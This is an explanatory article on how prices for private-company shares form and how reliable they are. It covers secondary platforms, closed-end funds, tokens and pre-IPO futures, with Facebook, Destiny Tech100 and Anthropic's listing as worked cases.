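Investors traded Facebook's shares privately for about four years before its IPO in May 2012, and the prices in those trades show most of the ways a secondary price can be wrong. Fortune's *Facebook's pre-IPO pricing history* (2012) tracks the price on SecondMarket, one of the two main platforms at the time. The price was $3.50 a share when an employee first asked about selling in early 2008, and between $1 and $2 a year later. It reached $21.32 at the end of 2010 and $42.72 shortly before the IPO.

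Buyers on SecondMarket and its rival, SharesPost, could value the same company very differently. Adweek's *Facebook Share Price* reports that SharesPost put Facebook at $11.5 billion a week after SecondMarket trades had valued it at $17 billion. Prices could also jump on little news. Primack's (2012) *Facebook shares pop on secondary markets* reports that one SharesPost auction cleared at $34 a share on January 24 and another at $40 on February 2. In between, Facebook filed for an IPO that most investors already expected.

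The last private auction, on March 30, sold units of a vehicle holding Facebook shares at $44.10 each. VentureBeat (2012) gives the valuation at that price as $104 billion, based on 2.358 billion shares and options. Seven weeks later the IPO price of $38 also valued Facebook at $104 billion, according to Goizueta Business Library's *Facebook IPO*. The auction's buyers had paid 16% more per share than the IPO's buyers, but comparing the two valuations would miss this because the IPO figure implies more shares, about 2.7 billion. The shares gained 23 cents on their first day, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook IPO* describes how the underwriters bought stock to keep the price up.

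Somebody paid each of these prices. Such a price is misleading when a reader treats it as what most holders could get or what the share's payoffs are worth, because it can be higher or lower than either.

### What pushes the price up

Sought-after companies have many more would-be buyers than sellers. According to Freewritings.law's *What's Driving Private Market Activity in 2026* (2026), buyers placed 92% of orders in defense technology and 79% in AI. Because nobody can sell the shares short, the few on offer go to the most optimistic buyers, as in Scheinkman and Xiong's model. By contrast, sellers placed 85% of orders in commerce and marketplaces and 73% in enterprise software, so buyers there can choose among sellers and bargain.

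Holders who don't need money can also wait for a high bid. Suppose five buyers value a common share of the example company at $24, $29, $34, $39 and $44, an average of $34. A holder who thinks the share is worth $38 will sell only to the last two. The recorded trades will then average $41.50, 22% above the average buyer's valuation. If bad news takes $8 off every buyer's estimate, the holder won't sell to any of them, and the latest recorded price will still be from before the news.

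Research on European "grey markets" shows the same mechanism at work. In these markets, mostly small investors agree on prices for a company's shares in the weeks before its IPO, for delivery once it lists. Cornelli, Goldreich and Ljungqvist (2005), in *Investor Sentiment and Pre-IPO Markets*, modelled what the larger investors who receive shares in the IPO will do with them:

first-day price = the larger of V and G − λ × S

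V is what the larger investors think a share is worth, G is what the small investors think it is worth, S is the number of shares to sell, and λ is the price drop needed to sell each extra share. When G is high, the larger investors sell to the small ones and the price follows G. When G is low, the larger investors keep their shares and the price stays near V.

Data from IPOs between 1995 and 2002 fit this pattern. Grey-market prices predicted first-day prices well when they were high, but much less well when they were low. About three quarters of the IPOs had a grey-market price above the middle of the banks' initial price range. For those, Cornelli and her co-authors estimate that overoptimism raised the first-day price by 40.5% on average, and that prices then fell by 12% to 21% over the next year, depending on the benchmark.

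The 40.5% figure probably doesn't apply to American private shares, whose buyers are mostly professionals. *Secondary Markets for Private Company Shares* (Livne, 2012) reports that institutions were the buyers in 72.8% of SecondMarket's trades by value in 2011. But someone who holds private shares can also choose between selling to an optimist and keeping them.

Some buyers pay for access as well as for the share. Stanford and colleagues note that startups often block trades, so shares that can be sold are scarce. Some of the demand comes from investors who missed a funding round. Freewritings.law reports that the median company-run sale program now starts only four months after the last round, which suggests that many programs are meant for these investors. Livne adds that a secondary purchase can let a new investor take part in later rounds, and an investor who wants that will pay more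 than the share alone is worth. An SPV's entry fee can raise the quoted price further.

Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, warned in 2016 that secondary deals could amplify "errors or misconceptions in valuation". Lincoln Daily News' *Better rules, long IPO*, which reports her warning, also quotes an investor at the venture firm Bessemer who says some buyers "are really just betting on a name".

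### What pushes the price down

Secondary prices can be too low because many sellers need cash. Livne reports that former employees made 79.3% of the sales on SecondMarket by value in 2011, and current employees another 11.1%. Few of them have another way to turn their shares into cash, so they bargain from a weak position. In the search model of Duffie and colleagues, with one meeting a year, cutting a seller's bargaining power from half to a tenth raised the discount from 13% to 19%.

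Buyers also offer less when they can't see the accounts, and Zheng and Wilkins point out that many secondary trades come without information rights. In 2012, SecondMarket required companies to give eligible buyers financial information, while SharesPost traded shares without the company's involvement and published its own research reports. Poor information can also raise the price, because buyers who know little disagree more and the most optimistic one may win. Individuals typically paid more than institutions for Facebook shares, perhaps because they knew less, or perhaps only because institutions bought larger blocks and bargained harder.

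Share class accounts for a large part of many discounts. In the example company, it explained a 31% discount, from the $50 price of Series E to the $34.44 model value of a common share. AngelList's *How Volatile Is Late-Stage VC?* disputes discounts that large and, based on its research on startup volatility, suggests that employees ask for close to the last round's price. Preferences matter less if a few huge successes provide most of the value, because every preferred class converts to common in a success. But Gornall and Strebulaev found almost the same median gap between headline and model value at 50% volatility as at 110%, so high volatility alone doesn't seem enough to remove the discount.

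Buyers also want a reward for waiting, which Zheng and Wilkins say typically takes three to five years. The Series E investors have to wait too, so the $50 already includes some of that reward, and only the extra reward a secondary buyer wants widens the discount. Suppose the Series E investors wanted 3% a year for holding shares they can't easily sell, and the buyer of common shares wants 5%. Over four years, the difference multiplies the price by (1.03 ÷ 1.05)⁴, or 0.926. That lowers $34.44 to $31.89, a 36% discount to the last round. If the seller is in a hurry and gives up another 10%, the price falls to $28.70, and a database would show a 43% discount even though the company has lost no value.

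One piece of evidence suggests that the downward pressures on secondary prices used to outweigh the upward ones. Treasury & Risk's *Facebook Insiders May Limit IPO* (2012) quotes a finding by the appraisal firm Pluris that shares in widely traded private companies that listed in 2011 had sold for 25% to 30% less than the IPO price in the two months before listing. But the sample contains only companies that completed an IPO, and even fair prices would look low in such a group because buyers had to allow for the chance that the IPO would fail.

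### Trades, bids, asking prices and modelled prices

A price listed on a secondary trading platform may not be one that anyone paid. Forge shows its users the highest bid, the lowest asking price, the last matched trade and its own modelled price. The bids are non-binding, so a buyer can withdraw. An asking price is what a seller hopes to get. The last match is a price that a buyer and seller accepted, but Forge warns that it can become outdated after a new funding round or a change of leadership.

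Suppose the engineer's sale at $40 is the only completed trade in the example company, and the platform now shows a highest bid of $36 and a lowest asking price of $46.

| Price | Per share | × 100 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Last round (Series E) | $50 | $5.0bn |
| Lowest asking price | $46 | $4.6bn |
| Last completed trade | $40 | $4.0bn |
| Highest bid | $36 | $3.6bn |

A news report could use any of these as the company's valuation. The gap between the bid and asking prices is about 24% of the $41 midpoint. Cornelli and her co-authors considered the 9.5% average gap in the European grey markets very wide.

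Forge combines such figures into the Forge Price, which it calculates daily for about 200 late-stage companies. Forge lists three inputs: trades on its own and other platforms, funding-round prices from certificates of incorporation, and current bids and asking prices on its marketplace. A proprietary model weights them by source type and age. The result can differ from both the last closed trade and the 90-day average of closed trades, for example when a company has raised money since the last trade.

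The weights matter a lot when there is little data. A simple model that gives the last round a weight of 50%, the last trade 30% and the midpoint of bid and ask 20% would put the example company's share at $45.20. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, the same data would give $42.30. The company's implied valuation would be $4.5 billion with the first set of weights and $4.2 billion with the second. Both figures blend a Series E price with prices for common shares.

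A chart of a modelled price can look like a stock chart even when almost nothing has traded. Levine (2025), in *Private Markets Get More Public*, found only two changes in Stripe's Forge Price on Yahoo Finance in early 2025, from $25.77 to $27.50 in January and to $35.95 on February 28. Levine thought the chart might reflect two trades, or fewer. The second change came in the same month as the tender offer that valued Stripe at $91.5 billion, so the model may have incorporated the tender price.

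Forge acknowledges in its legal notices that the daily figure may rest on only a handful of trades, bids and asking prices, and it doesn't guarantee that the data are accurate or reliable. The notice for its index of private companies, Forge (2023), adds that the index price isn't necessarily one at which anybody could buy or sell, that the method is "inherently subjective", and that Forge tested the index on past data with the benefit of hindsight. Forge's affiliates also earn money by arranging trades in the same companies' shares. Lawyers write such notices to limit liability, so the notices don't prove that the prices are bad, but a buyer should not treat a Forge Price as an offer.

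A platform price that matches the last round is only weak evidence that either is right, because the platform uses the round as an input. EquityZen, for example, starts from the last round, which it calls its anchor price, and then adjusts for listed peers, past trades and company news (Lynch, 2026, *Demystifying the Price Tag*). Some data firms helpfully publish a measure of confidence alongside the price. Morningstar describes a score from 1 to 10 by the trading platform Zanbato, based on the number and age of trades, the volume, the gap between bids and asking prices, and the balance of buyers and sellers.

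### Why average discounts mislead

Reports on the secondary market often give one average discount to the last round. It depends heavily on when that round took place. Zheng and Wilkins reproduce a chart by Forge that sorts companies by the year of their last funding round:

| Year of last round | Median discount |
|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 46% |
| 2019 | 60% |
| 2020 | 31% |
| 2021 | 59% |
| 2022 | 54% |
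| 2023 | 45% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 5% |
| 2026 | 0% |

The companies in the 2021 group last raised money at the peak, so most of their discount probably comes from an old headline valuation, and the 59% doesn't mean that buyers underpay for them. The chart includes every completed trade since each company's last round, so the 2021 group mixes trades from 2022 with trades from 2026 and doesn't show prices on one day.

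Platforms report different discounts and premiums because they trade different companies. The median trade on Forge in June 2026 was exactly at the last round's price, according to Forge's *As pipeline fills, IPO performance remains uneven* (2026). The average trade on EquityZen in the second quarter was at a 38% discount, according to Lynch's *Secondary Spotlight* (2026). Comparing averages would probably widen the gap, since Forge's largest premiums would pull its average above the last round's price. In early 2025, Zanbato's trades averaged a 6% premium, according to PitchBook's *Unlocking Liquidity* (2025), while Lynch describes EquityZen's averages for late 2024 and 2025 as close to the 38% discount.

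Also, few of Forge's trades were close to the median. A quarter were at least 32% below the last round's price, and another quarter were at least 23% above it. A tenth were at least 79% above it.

An average discount can change even when no price does. EquityZen's average discount went from 8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 38% in the second. Lynch explains that companies that had been selling at premiums had recently gone public and were no longer in the sample. Suppose four of ten companies trade at a 30% premium and six at a 33% discount. The average discount is 8%. If three of the four companies at a premium go public, the average discount of the remaining seven is 24%, although their prices have not changed.

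The contrast between sectors is sharper. On EquityZen, 62% of AI trades in the second quarter of 2026 were above the last round's price, compared with 29% of software trades and none in fintech, healthcare or media. These figures can change quickly. In January 2026, Lynch had named fintech as a sector where strong demand was pushing more companies to a premium, and software had no premium trades in the first quarter.

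A premium for a common share implies a bigger rise in the company's value than it seems to. If a common share of the example company sold for $50, the same price as Series E, the company would have to be worth $5.1 billion on the original odds, 42% more than at the round. Some AI companies have grown that fast between rounds. In other cases, buyers may be paying for access, and the premium alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

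### Most companies never trade

Secondary trading is concentrated in a small group of companies. Zheng and Wilkins report that the 20 most traded companies on Hiive made up 86% of the value traded there in the second quarter of 2026, and the top five alone made up 50.3%. On Caplight, the top five accounted for 42% over twelve months. Hiive handled $3.5 billion of trades in the year to June. If the second-quarter split held all year, all the companies outside the top 20 together accounted for about $490 million of that.

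Size doesn't guarantee trading either. On EquityZen, companies worth more than $20 billion made up 54.3% of the volume in the second quarter, while those worth between $10 billion and $20 billion accounted for only 2.9%, down from a peak of 25% in early 2024. Almost all the volume, 98.6%, was in companies more than six years old.

Few private companies start trading on the secondary market. Caplight counted 70 that had their first secondary trade in 2025, according to The VC Corner's *A Founder's Guide to the Secondary Market in 2026* (2026). Those trades totalled $492 million, in a year with almost 15,000 American venture financings. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026) describes a similar divide among unicorns, where the top companies are repriced continuously and the rest aren't priced. This isn't new. In January 2012, SecondMarket let investors follow 18,716 private companies,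 and fewer than a third had even one follower. SharesPost had offers to buy or sell shares in only 23 companies.

An index of secondary prices covers only the companies that investors want to trade, so it can rise a lot while the typical private company, which has no secondary price, does badly.

### Are secondary prices the better signal?

Supporters of secondary prices point out that they are more recent than the alternatives. For a company last priced in 2021, a trade last month is better evidence of its value today than the old headline valuation, even if the seller was in a hurry. A secondary market can also have more buyers than a funding round, where one lead investor usually negotiates the price. More than 1,100 people and institutions took part in SharesPost's Facebook auctions and bought over $425 million of shares and units. Unlike appraisers, they risked their own or their clients'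 money.

Institutions have started to rely on secondary prices. Accounting rules rank fair values by how observable their inputs are. Most private shares are in the lowest group, Level 3, where values depend on the fund's own assumptions. A-Team Insight reports that some investors use combined secondary prices to move holdings up to Level 2. This gives them market data to show an auditor, but their valuations then change more between funding rounds. As more funds do this, their valuations become less useful as an independent check on secondary prices.

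One reason to doubt secondary prices is that many buyers haven't seen the company's accounts. Having many buyers makes a price more accurate only if their mistakes are independent, and buyers who all follow the same news about a famous company may make the same mistakes. For example, Livne reports that the board of the games company Zynga valued its common stock mainly on secondary trades, and called the buyers and sellers knowledgeable and sophisticated. The shares rose to $20 on SharesPost, but Zynga listed at $10 in December 2011 and closed its first day at $9.50.

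### Tests against later prices

Fortune's *What LinkedIn IPO means for private markets* (2011) called LinkedIn's IPO the first major test of secondary prices. An offer price slightly above the private price would have shown that the market worked, with buyers getting a modest discount for investing early and without full disclosure. LinkedIn's offer price met this test, but its shares then more than doubled. Livne compared private and IPO prices for five companies, and Facebook adds a sixth case.

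| Company | Private price | IPO price | IPO price against private price | First-day trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | about $10 | $17 | +70% | well above $17 |
| LinkedIn | $35 | $45 | +29% | closed at $94.25 |
| Fusion-io | $15 | $19 | +27% | closed at $22.50 |
| Jive Software | $12.50 | $12 | −4% | above $15 |
| Zynga | $20 | $10 | −50% | closed at $9.50 |
| Facebook | $44.10 | $38 | −14% | closed at $38.23 |

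The private price was too low in three cases and too high in three, and it missed the IPO price by 32% on average. Six companies are too few to show a bias. The comparison is also imperfect because Jive's private price was about six months old. Zynga doesn't match Pluris's finding that companies listing in 2011 had traded below their IPO price, which suggests that the results depend heavily on which companies are included.

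Livne also ran a regression, using attention instead of prices. SecondMarket let investors "watch" a company, and Livne compared the number of watchers just before an IPO with the share's first-day gain for 28 venture-backed companies that listed in 2011. Each tenfold increase in watchers went with a first-day gain about 11 percentage points higher, or 7 points with LinkedIn excluded. The relation was not significant after 5 or 20 days. This suggests popularity among private investors predicts an early jump, but the regression doesn't test whether the private price was right.

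The best academic evidence comes from Taiwan, which since 2005 has required companies to trade on its Emerging Stock Market for at least six months before an IPO. In *Pre-market Trading and IPO Pricing*, Chang, Chiang and colleagues (2017) found that companies' price-earnings ratios on this market shortly before the IPO explain about 90% of the variation in their ratios at the offer price. Prices on this market were also very informative about prices after the IPO, and more so for shares that traded more.

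The 90% means that companies with high ratios before the IPO also had high ratios in it. The earlier price would explain all of the variation even if every offer were exactly 35% below it. Offers in Taiwan were low, with an average underpricing of 55%. The bankers who set them could also see the earlier price. In Taiwan, every company must trade before its IPO, while in America the owners, buyers and board together decide which companies trade at all.

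Taiwan's results are still useful for an American reader because they suggest that the amount of trading matters. A price for one of the five most traded companies on Hiive deserves more trust than a price for a company with two trades a year, though nobody has measured how much more.

As of 2026, there seems to be no good published test of whether prices on American platforms predict a company's next funding round or its exit. Such a test would have to record prices for many companies on one date and follow all of them, including those that later fail or never trade again. It would also have to convert common and preferred prices to the same basis, and check whether the secondary price predicts better than the last round or the average fund mark. Forge, Hiive and Caplight have much of the data, but they sell price data or earn fees on trades, so a test by outside researchers would be more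 convincing.

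## Listed funds, tokens and pre-IPO futures

Forge's modelled price for a share changes daily even if nobody has traded it. Funds listed on a stock exchange, crypto tokens sold as claims on private shares, and futures on a company's value do trade every day, even though the private shares themselves don't. Small investors can usually buy these instruments without the company's consent, and their prices react to news within minutes. How much investors can learn about the company from those prices depends on how each instrument is tied to it.

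### What a listed fund's buyer pays for the companies

A closed-end fund does not redeem its shares, so investors who want to leave sell to other investors on an exchange, at whatever price they can get. Destiny Tech100, which listed in New York in March 2024, holds stakes in a few dozen private technology companies. Its shareholders own part of the fund, which often holds those stakes indirectly. According to Destiny Tech100's *Supplement No. 3* (2026), a regulatory filing from February, the fund gets most of its SpaceX exposure through five SPVs, which have further layers beneath them. Its Stripe exposure consists of forward contracts with shareholders whose identities the fund doesn't know.

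The fund reports its NAV each quarter, and the premium compares that with the market price:

premium = share price ÷ NAV − 1

On December 31, 2025, the NAV was $19.97 a share. PortfolioSavvy's *Security Snapshot* lists a price of $30.63 for that day, which is a 53% premium.

That figure understates what buyers paid for the companies. Of the fund's $434.0 million portfolio, $205.3 million was cash, which is worth exactly its face value. If the whole premium is for the private stakes, then

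price per dollar of private stakes = 1 + premium ÷ private share of the portfolio

The private share was 53%, so buyers paid about $2.01 for each dollar of private stakes, as valued by the fund. If one of those stakes had been Series E shares of the example company, marked at $50, the buyer would have paid about $100 a share. That implies a valuation of $10 billion, twice the headline valuation and almost three times the model value of $3.6 billion.

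This calculation spreads the premium evenly over the companies. If buyers instead paid the whole premium for SpaceX, which made up 16.3% of the portfolio, they valued SpaceX at 4.3 times the fund's mark. It isn't possible to tell from the fund's share price which assumption is more accurate.

An old NAV can distort the premium too. CEF Connect's *Destiny Tech100 Inc* (2026) listed a May 29 price of $52.50 alongside the December NAV, which gives a premium of 163%, although the page printed 92%. The same price was 53% above the June 30 NAV of $34.30 listed in Stock Analysis' *Destiny Tech100 Inc. (DXYZ)*.

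### Why the premium lasts

Exchange-traded funds rarely trade far from their net asset value. When a fund trades at a premium, large trading firms can deliver the underlying shares to it, receive new fund shares in return and sell those until the premium disappears. Closed-end funds don't have this arrangement, and even if they did, nobody could deliver SpaceX shares on demand. An outsider can try to short the fund's shares but can't hedge by buying its holdings at the values the fund assigns them.

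The premium can also grow before it shrinks. Two weeks after Destiny Tech100 listed, its shares traded at $64, more than 13 times the value of its assets, according to Bloomberg's *Private Tech Closed-End Fund Peels Back After 1,000% Surge* (2024). A similar fund, the Fundrise Innovation Fund, listed on March 19, 2026 and reached $575 a share within days. According to a headline on Stock Analysis' page, the fund rose 1,200%. Anyone who had sold it short at the start would have lost twelve times the sale price by then. After falling 45%, it still traded well above the value of its assets, according to Ji's *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*.

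People who already own fund shares can profit more safely by selling them. In *Another Destiny?* (2026), an investor describes holding Destiny Tech100 before it listed and selling every share as soon as possible, for a multiple of NAV. Insidervault's *DXYZ insider trading* (2026) shows that the fund's chief executive, Sohail Prasad, sold $14.0 million of shares in July 2025 at $34.14 each. Two weeks earlier, NAV had been $6.92 a share.

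The fund can sell new shares at the market price. In the last quarter of 2025 it sold 8.1 million for $244.6 million, or about $30 each. Its NAV per share at the start of that quarter was $11.37 (Destiny Tech100, 2025). With about 22 million shares outstanding after the sales, the new money alone would have raised the NAV to about $18.30. The NAV rose by 76% over the quarter, but roughly four fifths of that rise came from new buyers paying more than the assets were worth, and only the remainder from gains on the holdings. The rise therefore mostly did not reflect a boom in private technology companies.

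Such sales tend to shrink the premium over time, because they add fund shares without making the private shares easier to get. By early December 2026 the fund had 47.7 million shares, which traded at $25.89, 32% below the September NAV of $38.32. Some investors had bought the fund to get access to private companies, and that demand was disappearing as its biggest holdings listed. On the morning of Anthropic's IPO, before its shares began trading, the Fundrise fund fell 8.6% and Destiny Tech100 fell 4.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026).

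Cash in a fund magnifies the discount on its company stakes, as it does a premium. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that 40% of the fund was cash in November. On that estimate, a buyer in early December paid 46 cents for each dollar of the company stakes' reported value. Expenses could justify part of this discount, since they were 4.53% of assets in 2025 and five years at that rate would use up about a fifth of the assets. Buyers may also doubt the fund's valuations of its stakes. A similar fund run by the brokerage Robinhood had 67% of its net assets in restricted shares in June, and Robinhood's *Schedule of Investments* (2026) warns that a sale could bring materially more or less than the adviser's valuation.

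When a fund trades at a discount, large investors can push it to narrow the gap. Saba Capital, an investment firm that often presses closed-end funds to buy back shares or wind up, owns more than 10% of Destiny Tech100 and bought more at $24.25 on November 24. Outsiders have no comparable way to close a premium. Destiny Tech100 went from trading at almost five times NAV to about two thirds of NAV in under a year and a half. That range is far too wide for its share price to help much in valuing the companies it holds.

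### Tokens and the chain of claims

A tokenised private share is an entry on a blockchain that anyone with a crypto wallet can trade. Allium's *Gain exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI before the IPO* (2026) explains that tokens on the Solana blockchain are linked to shares through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). The holder has a claim on the token's issuer, the issuer has a stake in the SPV, and the SPV owns the shares or a stake in another SPV that does. The company may recognise the SPV but owes the token holder nothing.

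The token's price should follow the share's because the issuer is expected to sell or hand over the shares once they trade freely. Before then, the link is weak. If a token becomes overpriced, the issuer needs more shares to back new tokens, and it can't get them if the company blocks transfers. Someone who buys an underpriced token can profit only by waiting for the issuer to pay.

In April 2026, tokens on Jupiter, a Solana trading platform, implied a valuation of $1 trillion for Anthropic, which had raised money at $380 billion in February. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic’s Pre-IPO Valuation Hits $1 Trillion on Jupiter* compares that valuation with about $1 trillion on Forge and $851 billion on Hiive. The token price looked reasonable a few weeks later, when Anthropic raised money at $965 billion.

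In between, Anthropic had warned that unapproved transfers of its stock were void. Early reports put the fall in tokens linked to the company at 34% to 40%, while Datawallet's *How to Trade Tokenized Anthropic Futures (Pre-IPO)* gives 40% to 50% within a week for tokens that one issuer, PreStocks, had backed with SPVs. A price that implied a $1 trillion valuation before a 40% fall would have implied $600 billion after it, in the same month that professional investors bought in at $965 billion. The fall seems better explained by doubt about the chain of claims connecting the tokens to the stock. If the company's value had not changed and a void transfer would leave holders with nothing, traders who saw a 40% chance of that outcome would be expected to lower the price by 40%.

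Some platforms instead sold tokens for shares they hoped to receive in an IPO. *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how Binance Wallet offered Anthropic tokens at the IPO price plus a 5% fee. Customers committed $500 million within hours. Minutes after the shares began trading, the platform said it had too few shares, promised refunds and split the tokens it had among eligible customers for free. It had already cancelled a similar offer at SpaceX's IPO in June, when investors asked for more than four times the shares on sale and its token provider couldn't get enough.

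Buyers of such tokens face a selection problem. A platform has the most trouble getting shares in the most popular IPOs, so its customers will tend to receive their full order when demand is weak and the shares are more likely to fall. The customers' commitments show demand at the offer price, but not how much more anyone would pay.

### How pre-IPO futures work

Most futures on private companies are perpetual futures, or perps, which have no expiry date. The buyer gains when the contract's price rises and the seller gains when it falls, so pessimists can bet against the company. The two sides settle the difference in cash or a digital equivalent. Holders get no equity, votes or dividends (Babypips, 2026). Anthropic's warning could not void the contracts because no shares change hands.

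Since a perp never expires, exchanges use funding payments to hold it near a reference price, called the index. In the simplest version, holders pay or receive at regular intervals

funding payment = size of position × (contract price − index) ÷ index

When a perpetual future trades above its index, buyers pay sellers, which encourages selling. When it trades below, sellers pay buyers. For a listed share, the index is the price on the stock exchange. If the contract trades above that price, a trader can buy the share, sell the contract and collect the payments until the gap closes.

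A private company has no such price, so somebody has to construct the index. Helix's *Introducing the Anthropic Pre-IPO Perpetual Futures Market* (2025) describes a feed built from secondary platforms, private deals and valuation benchmarks. DefiLlama's *The rise of HIP-3 pre-IPO markets, and how to price them* explains a different method, which combines the perp's own order book with outside prices and gives the order book more weight as its volume grows. Let w be that weight, P the price on the order book and O the outside estimate:

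index = w × P + (1 − w) × O

gap that funding acts on = (1 − w) × (P − O)

Suppose a perpetual future trades at $105 and the outside estimate is $85. If the order book has no weight in the reference price, the gap is $20 and buyers pay heavily to keep their positions. If it has a 90% weight, the reference price is $103 and the gap is only $2. As trading increases, the outside estimate restrains the price less. That makes sense if the traders are well informed, but otherwise the contract is mostly tracking its own price.

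Exchanges also limit movements in the index. Kraken's *Trade Anthropic and Open AI at up to 5x leverage* describes an index that is smoothed and tightly bounded so that a brief price spike in a thin market doesn't wipe out traders who have borrowed. Such an index will probably also be slow to reflect real news.

Once a company lists, its pre-IPO futures can be tied to a public share price. Some contracts then close at a public price named in their rules, while others stay open and switch their index to the stock exchange price. Someone who bought at $105 and settled at Anthropic's opening price of $111.50 gained $6.50, but would have lost about $8 by settling at the first day's close, near $97. Before comparing a quote with an IPO price, a reader has to know which public price the contract uses and whether its unit is one share or a fraction of the company's value, adjusted for any stock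 split.

### The record against first-day prices

Pre-IPO contracts on Anthropic are the best-documented case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026) reports that one traded at $98 on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid on November 10, 2026, when the company planned to sell shares at $70 to $78. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Prices Nasdaq IPO at $83 for $1.5T Valuation* (2026) reports contract prices of $90 to $100 over the following week and $105 on the morning of the listing.

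| Anthropic price | Per share | Contract at $105 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| IPO offer | $83 | 27% higher |
| Opening trade | $111.50 | 6% lower |
| First-day close | about $97 | 8% higher |

The contract's final price of $105 was closer than the $83 offer price to both the opening and closing prices on the first day. This is a weak test, because banks usually set the offer below the price they expect in trading. The contract's quote nine days earlier was within about a dollar of the close, so its later rise to $105 brought it closer to the opening price but further from the close. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, mentions that grey markets had pointed to a 27% rise, but this is not independent confirmation, since 27% above $83 is the same $105.

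Earlier prices were rougher. Coinbase opened an Anthropic contract at $1,728 on June 22, and it fell about 7% within a day, according to Yellow's *Is The Anthropic Perp Sell-Off A Warning For Pre-IPO Crypto Bets?*. The opening price implied a valuation of about $1.7 trillion, using the share count behind Hiive's April figure, roughly a billion. Five months later, the offer valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and the first day's close valued it at about $1.75 trillion. Coinbase had warned customers that the IPO price could differ by 25% in either direction.

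In a second listing, SpaceX priced its IPO at $135, and the shares opened 11% higher, at about $150, and closed at about $161. Daily trading in its pre-IPO contracts had grown from $77,000 to $1.4 billion once the listing became official, Allium reports. At a comparable stage before their listings, traders held $251 million of open SpaceX contracts and $422 million of Anthropic ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026). Quotes from a market that size deserve some trust, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of final contract prices with first-day prices across many listings, including disappointing ones.

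Pessimists can sell these contracts, but a temporary price rise can wipe them out before they are proved right. A trader who sold Anthropic at $90 with fivefold leverage would have lost the whole stake at $108, and so by the $111.50 opening, even though the close was only 8% above the sale price. The Block's *As SpaceX's listing nears, are pre-IPO perps crypto's next big market?* quotes a trader on an earlier contract for a company whose valuation went from $56.4 billion to $106.8 billion in a short time. After a few such episodes, sellers may well demand a higher price before they bet against a popular company.

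### When the anchor is an estimate

Allium found that perpetual futures on OpenAI and Anthropic anticipated the terms of the companies' next funding rounds, although only about $100,000 of each traded per day. This suggests that even thinly traded markets can produce informative prices. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, because the press was already reporting investor offers at valuations of up to $800 billion in April. Traders could have moved the price on that news alone, and at such low volume a single determined buyer could have moved it too.

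These markets are most useful in the last weeks before a listing, when traders know the offer range and will soon learn whether they were right. At that point, an actively traded futures contract is probably the best public forecast of the first day's price. Judging by the European grey markets, it is probably not the best forecast of the price a year later.

When a company has no listing date, the price of a perpetual future on it depends on an index that may include Forge or Hiive quotes, and traders on those platforms can see the future's price, so the prices can influence each other. In April, the token price and the prices on Forge and Hiive all implied a valuation for Anthropic between $851 billion and $1 trillion, but a cautious reader would have counted them as little more than one estimate.

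## How private prices compare with later IPO and acquisition prices

When a private company goes public or is bought outright, its new price can be compared with its earlier private ones. In *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026), Stanford, Zheng and Hu of PitchBook found that 14 of the 17 unicorns that went public in 2025 did so at a lower valuation than they had received in private rounds. The result depends on how the comparison is made, and many companies never get a later price, so this finding does not prove that private prices are too high.

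### Setting up a fair comparison

A company's valuation rises whenever it issues shares, even if no shareholder gains. Suppose the example company sells 20 million more shares at $50 after its Series E round, grants 5 million more options, and then lists at $48, selling 15 million new shares in the IPO.

| | Shares and options | Price per share | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E round | 100m | $50 | $5.0bn |
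| After the next round | 120m | $50 | $6.0bn |
| IPO, before the new shares | 125m | $48 | $6.0bn |
| IPO, with the new shares | 140m | $48 | $6.72bn |

A newspaper could report that the company listed 34% above its Series E valuation, even though every Series E investor has lost 4%. The change in share price is the growth in valuation divided by the growth in the number of shares. Before counting the new shares issued in the IPO, the valuation grew 20% and the number of shares grew 25%, so the share price is 1.20 ÷ 1.25 = 0.96 times the Series E price.

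The error can also go the other way, because some IPO valuations leave out stock options. Square's IPO valuation implied about a quarter fewer shares than its last headline valuation did.

Share prices also need adjusting for splits and conversion terms. A two-for-one split halves the price, and a reverse split before an IPO, which combines shares, raises it. Some preferred shares convert into more than one common share, as Square's did under its ratchet, so the value of each preferred share at the IPO is the IPO price times the number of common shares it converts into.

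The next adjustment is for the market. If a share goes from $50 to $60 in two years while listed technology shares rise by 30%, it has lost about 8% relative to them (1.20 ÷ 1.30). Startup share prices usually move more than the market, so 8% may understate the loss. If the share tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%, the market's rise alone would have taken it to $80, and news specific to the company lowered its price by 25% from there.

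### Which two prices to compare

The gap between a company's private and public prices depends on which public price is used. The software company Apigee sold shares at $22.116 in its last private round, and its IPO price was $17, or 23% lower. Abelson and Narasin's *IPO Scorecard* calls this an "IPO Down Round". The first trade was at $20, only 10% below the private price.

The choice of public price matters even more for the design software company Figma. Its IPO in July 2025 valued it 56.7% above its peak private valuation. The shares rose roughly 250% on the first day, then fell 69.6% from that day's close by December 31.

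| Figma in 2025 | Compared with its private peak |
|---|---|
| IPO offer price | +57% |
| First day's close | about +450% |
| December 31 | about +67% |

Most private investors can't sell until the lock-up ends, often about six months after the IPO, and by then the price has usually fallen. PitchBook studied 290 unicorn IPOs worldwide since 2016 and found that 42.8% had beaten a global share index after seven days, but only 27.3% had after 180 days. American listings trailed the index by a median of 38.4% after 180 days. Of the 31 listings worth more than $10 billion, four beat the index.

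Comparing private prices only with the first day's closing price tends to make them look more justified than they were. One exception is Reddit, which listed in 2024 at $6.4 billion, below its last private round, but was worth more than $29 billion by the end of the year, according to TrueBridge Capital, an investment firm. The price after the lock-up, adjusted for market movements since the private round, is probably the best single measure of what a private investor could actually get. The offer price is a better measure of how much the company could raise.

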